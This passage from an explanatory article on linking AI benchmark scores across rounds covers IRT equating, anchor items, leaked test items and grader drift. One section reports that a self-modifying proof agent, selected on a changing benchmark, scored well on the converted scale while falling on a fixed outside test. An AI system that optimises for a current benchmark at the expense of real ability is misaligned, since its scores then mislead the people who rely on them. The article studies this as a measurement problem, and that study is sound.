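| Average | −0.5 | 0.6 |
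| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.89 |

*A* is the ratio of the standard deviations, and *B* makes the averages agree:

*A* = 0.89 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.8

*B* = 0.6 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1.0

A new model with an ability of 0.5 on round 2's scale therefore has an ability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.4 on round 1's. It is better than an old model with an ability of 1.2 on round 1's scale, even though 0.5 is less than 1.2. If the rounds share models instead of items, the same formulas work with the models' abilities in place of the item difficulties.

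Real estimates do not line up so neatly. Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, simulated two 20-item tests with 10 items in common and 500 test-takers each, then estimated *A* and *B* in three ways. The last column converts an ability of 2 on the second test's scale:

| What the method compares | *A* | *B* | Converted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average discriminations and difficulties | 0.71 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
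| Spread and average of difficulties | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| Whole curves of ability against passing | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.83 |
| True values in the simulation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.10 |

The method based on the spread of difficulties did worst because a few easy items got extreme difficulty estimates on the second test. All three methods convert an average ability fairly well, but they give different results for the strongest test-takers, which in a benchmark are the leading models.

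A builder can also skip *A* and *B* by fixing the common items at their old values and estimating everything else around them.

### AI benchmarks linked in this way

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) used common items, called anchors, to add new datasets to a collection. They chose 100 anchors from each dataset and, once they had estimated each anchor's difficulty and discrimination, kept those values fixed. A new model answers only the anchors, and the method predicts its score on the full datasets. With about 400 models, the predictions were off by 2–3 points on average, and the error did not grow as more datasets were added to the chain.

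Anchors had to cover the whole range of items. Choosing only the items with the highest discrimination gave much larger errors. The method also needed many models to estimate the items' values, about 100 on one of the two collections. The chains consisted of existing datasets in random order, so later steps did not bring in stronger models, whereas new rounds of a benchmark do.

Generated items can also serve as anchors. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a panel of models to estimate the difficulty of generated items, then places later items on the same scale. If a new model is much stronger or weaker than the panel, its ability is hard to estimate because few anchors are near its level. The method then generates more items at that level.

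It is easier to give every version of a test to the same models than to the same students, who can seldom sit them all. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same models answer every subset of a large item collection, so scores from different subsets can be put on a common scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 whole benchmarks through 179 models. They treated each benchmark like one large item:

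expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations, but models that had taken several benchmarks connected the rest. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

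The newest benchmarks' difficulty was the hardest to estimate. Most models scored near zero on them, so Ho and colleagues think they overestimated it. The same would happen with a new round if every model it shares with earlier rounds failed it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a similar scale to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half the tasks at a given level would solve 75% of them with 200 more points and 90% with 400 more.

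Few studies have linked two versions of the same benchmark. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the time-horizon measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For seven models measured on both versions, Costa fitted

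log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* × log₂(old horizon)

The estimated slope *β* was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor. At a slope of 1.21, a model whose old horizon was 8 times another's has a new horizon about 12 times the other's, so no single multiplier can convert old results to new ones.

The answer can also depend on which scale a researcher uses. For six models that took both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log odds but 1.31 in percentage points. MMLU-Pro appears harder by a similar amount for every model in log odds, but in percentage points it also appears to spread the models further apart. The two tests also differ in content, so the comparison does not isolate a change in difficulty.

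Six or seven common models are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that a builder would need 23–31 common models to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Choosing common models that cover the whole range of ability could reduce that number.

### What breaks a link

If items common to two rounds leak into training data after the first, linking the rounds through those items falsely shows a gain in ability and makes the new items look harder than they are. Suppose the models in both rounds are equally able, and those in round 1 pass 50% of the common items. After the leak, the models in round 2 pass 70% of the common items but still only 50% of the new ones.

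If only a few of the items shared by both rounds leak, they can be identified because they become easier relative to the other shared items. This comparison can't detect a leak that affects all the shared items equally. Running an unchanged round 1 model on round 2 can reveal such a leak, because that model cannot have learned the items since round 1. But if the model had already memorized some round 1 items, round 2 will look harder than it is.

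**Changed wording.** When comparing scores between rounds, a reworded item counts as a new item, because rewording alone can change whether a model passes. The prompt, tools and time limit also have to stay the same. Translation is an extreme case of rewording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests whether items keep the same order of difficulty and discrimination in every language version of a benchmark, and reports no known earlier systematic check of this for language models.

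**Items that favor one model family.** A single ability number cannot describe a model that is unusually good at one subject. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the shared scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If a builder links two rounds through Claude models alone, and the new round contains more coding, the new round will look easier than it is for other models. The builder should calculate the link separately for each family and check whether the results agree. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which also puts benchmarks on a shared scale, includes an optional correction for such departures from the predicted scores.

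### A scale that depends on one agent

The simplest way to link scores from different rounds uses one common model and a ratio. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean and repeatedly rewrites its own code. Lean checks every proof, so the grader stays fixed while the benchmark gets harder.

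The benchmark has 76 tasks. After each generation of agents, the system looks at the best one, the champion. If it solved more than 30% of the tasks, the system replaces up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved. It then runs the champion on the new benchmark and updates a difficulty coefficient, *c*, which starts at 1:

new *c* = old *c* × (champion's old score ÷ champion's new score)

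An agent's converted score is its share of solved tasks multiplied by the current *c*. If a champion solves 30 tasks before the change and 24 after it, *c* rises by a factor of 1.25, so the champion's converted score stays the same.

Over 15 generations *c* rose to 3.17. Li and colleagues also ran selected agents on a fixed outside test of 244 problems that played no part in selection. Multiplying the published solve rates by *c* allows a comparison:

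| Agent | Generation | Share of current tasks solved | *c* | Converted score | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| c12 | 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| c52 | 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| c99 | 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| c144 | 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The moving scale and the outside test both show a large improvement from start to finish, but they conflict in the middle. c52 is as good as c12 on the moving scale and nearly twice as good as the starting agent, but on the outside test it solved less than a third as many problems as c12 and slightly fewer than the starting agent.

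Chance in the outside test cannot explain a gap of 27 points on 244 problems. The outside test consists of competition-style problems from a collection called miniF2F, while the changing benchmark also contains very easy lemmas and very hard university competition problems. Agent c52 may have suited the changing benchmark's mix. Li and colleagues say that selection rewards performance on the current benchmark, not on the outside test. Whatever the cause, anyone who followed only the converted scores would have missed the fall.

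Agent c52 was also the champion of its generation, so its results set the next conversion. The published figures imply that the number of tasks it solved fell from 25 to 21, which raised *c* from 2.07 to 2.47. An agent with different strengths could have produced a different factor.

More basically, the ratio works only if harder tasks lower every agent's score by the same proportion. But every agent in the generation had solved the retired tasks, so agents that fail all the replacements lose the same number of points. Suppose a weak agent solved 12 tasks and the champion solved 30. If both fail all six replacements, the champion drops to 24 and the weak agent to 6. Multiplying by 1.25 restores the champion's 30 but gives the weak agent only 7.5. A weak agent that first appears after the change therefore looks worse than an equally weak one from before it.

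Several common agents of different strengths would expose this flaw. The best model is not always the most useful one to compare others against. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined tests in which a judge compares each model's responses with those of one fixed model. When that model was OpenAI's o3, it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help separate them.

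### How linking errors add up

Each link in a chain adds its own error. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, relative to the score itself, is

√((1 − *p*) ÷ (*pn*))

A score of 35% on 76 tasks has a relative standard error of √(0.65 ÷ (76 × 0.35)), or about 16%. The ratio of two such scores has a relative error of about 16% × √2 ≈ 22% if the tasks are unrelated. When *k* ratios are multiplied, the error grows roughly with √*k*.

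Shared tasks reduce the error a great deal. If the champion's results on 70 of the 76 tasks stay the same, only the six replacements matter. With a 35% chance of solving each, the number it solves varies by about 1.2 tasks, or 5% of a score of 23 tasks. In the Lean study *c* changed 11 times:

| Number of links | All tasks replaced each time | 6 of 76 tasks replaced each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% |
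| 4 | 44% | 10% |
| 11 | 73% | 17% |

The percentages in the last column are a lower limit, because the agents' results vary from run to run. Li and colleagues report noticeable instability on borderline problems. This variation can also bias *c* upward. A champion is the best of several agents, so its score probably owes something to luck and may fall when it runs again. If each champion had solved 26 tasks but typically solved 25, *c* would rise by an extra 4% at each link and be about 1.5 times too high after 11 links.

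Even so, random error in the seven small links from generation 2 to generation 9 is unlikely to explain the mismatch between c12 and c52. The difference in content and the assumption behind the ratio are more likely causes, and sharing more tasks would not remove either.

Links based on item difficulties accumulate error too. With a panel of *N* models, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly 2.5 ÷ √*N* when discriminations are near 1. If two rounds use separate panels of ten models and share 20 items, *B* has a standard error of about 0.25, enough to change a 50% chance of passing by 6 percentage points. After four such links, the standard error is about 0.5.

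A builder can avoid most of this by comparing distant rounds directly. Running c12 on the generation 9 benchmark would have taken only 76 more attempts and shown whether c52 was really as good. A fixed outside test also allows comparison across all rounds, as long as it stays secret and does not saturate.

### Changing the grader

A new grader changes the scale even if every item stays the same. In the earlier comparison of two judges for Meta's coding tasks, one gave scores about 11.5 points higher for the same work. Before switching, the builder should have both graders mark the same stored responses. Suppose that, of 500 responses, the new grader passes 15% that the old one failed and fails 5% that the old one passed. The switch then raises scores by 10 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

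That average may not apply to every model, so re-grading all the old responses is safer than adding 10 points to the old scores. The stored set should also include responses from recent models.

With stored responses and one old model, a builder can separate the possible causes of a lower score, such as the fall from 80% to 74% in the earlier example of a developer's model and its successor:

| Model | Items | Grader | Score | Change from the row above |
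|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Round 1 | Old | 80% | |
| Old | Round 1 | New | 76% | −4 points from the grader |
| Old | Round 2 | New | 69% | −7 points from the items |
| New | Round 2 | New | 74% | +5 points from the model |

The successor is better, although its published score is 6 points lower. Only the third row requires new responses from the old model.

Sometimes the grader changes without the builder's knowledge because a company updates the model behind it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a continuous check for this. People mark a fixed set of responses once, and the current grader keeps re-marking them alongside its normal work. The tested system cannot affect these old responses, so a change in the grader's marks on them means the grader has changed. When scores on new responses fall, the method attributes the drop to the grader if the fixed set triggers an alarm before the drop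 or soon after it, and to the tested system otherwise.

Li tried this with two real changes. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter prompt, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new mark raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each repetition is another chance to cross the 5% threshold by luck, so Li uses a test designed for repeated checking. The runs repeat the same two changes, so they are weaker evidence about subtler changes.

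### Systems in which the grader evolves

Some systems replace the grader on purpose. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which agents improve together with the graders that score them. The search is meant partly for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing scientific papers.

The search runs in stages. Within a stage, a single fixed grader marks every agent. Meanwhile, candidate graders mark a fixed set of work with known outcomes, such as papers that reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a candidate replaces the current grader only if it does better on this set.

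The system then erases every score that depended on the old grader. Iacob and colleagues do not rescale these scores, because that would mix evidence from two standards. They keep the agents' outputs, and the new grader marks an old output only when the search needs it. The system also replaces the grader less often as the search goes on. If each stage ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 re-markings, compared with about 500,000 if everything were re-marked after each evaluation.

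The fixed set limits grader drift but doesn't eliminate it. If the estimate of each grader's accuracy is within 3 points of the truth, a replacement can still be up to 6 points worse than its predecessor. The system can also reward graders for rejecting work that an earlier grader accepted, which changes the standard for choosing graders.

Graders' scores can be compared across stages as long as the fixed set alone decides between them, and so can the scores of coding agents that face fixed software tests. Paper-writing agents' scores cannot, so the search can identify the best writer only within each stage. Iacob and colleagues therefore had outside judges, which never changed, compare the writers afterwards. These judges accepted 40.5% of papers from the evolved writers and 21.8% from the baseline. Readers of a public benchmark expect to compare this year's models with last year's, so its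 builder would have to do the re-marking that this search mostly avoids.

### What to store for each round

A total score is not enough to link two rounds later. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for results on every item in a common format, and Costa would also have forecasters report the exact model, tools, judge and computing budget behind each score. A benchmark builder needs these records:

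| Record | Why a later builder needs it |
|---|---|
| Each item's permanent identifier, exact wording, key and tests, with the generator's version | To confirm that a common item really is unchanged |
| When each item entered, changed, leaked or left the benchmark, and why | To exclude unsuitable anchors |
| Every model's full response to every item, including crashes and time-outs | To mark old work with a new grader |
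| The exact version of each model, with its prompt, tools, reasoning setting and limits | To repeat the run under the same conditions |
| The grader's version, prompt and settings, and each verdict | To separate a change of grader from a change of model |
| The responses that people marked, with their marks | To check whether the grader has drifted |
| The common items and models behind each link, with *A*, *B* and their standard errors | To recalculate the link if an anchor proves faulty |

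The builder also needs models that will still be available in later rounds. A company can withdraw or alter a model that it offers only through its own service, and nobody can then run the original version on a new round. Costa therefore recommends repeatedly testing the same panel of open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can run years later.
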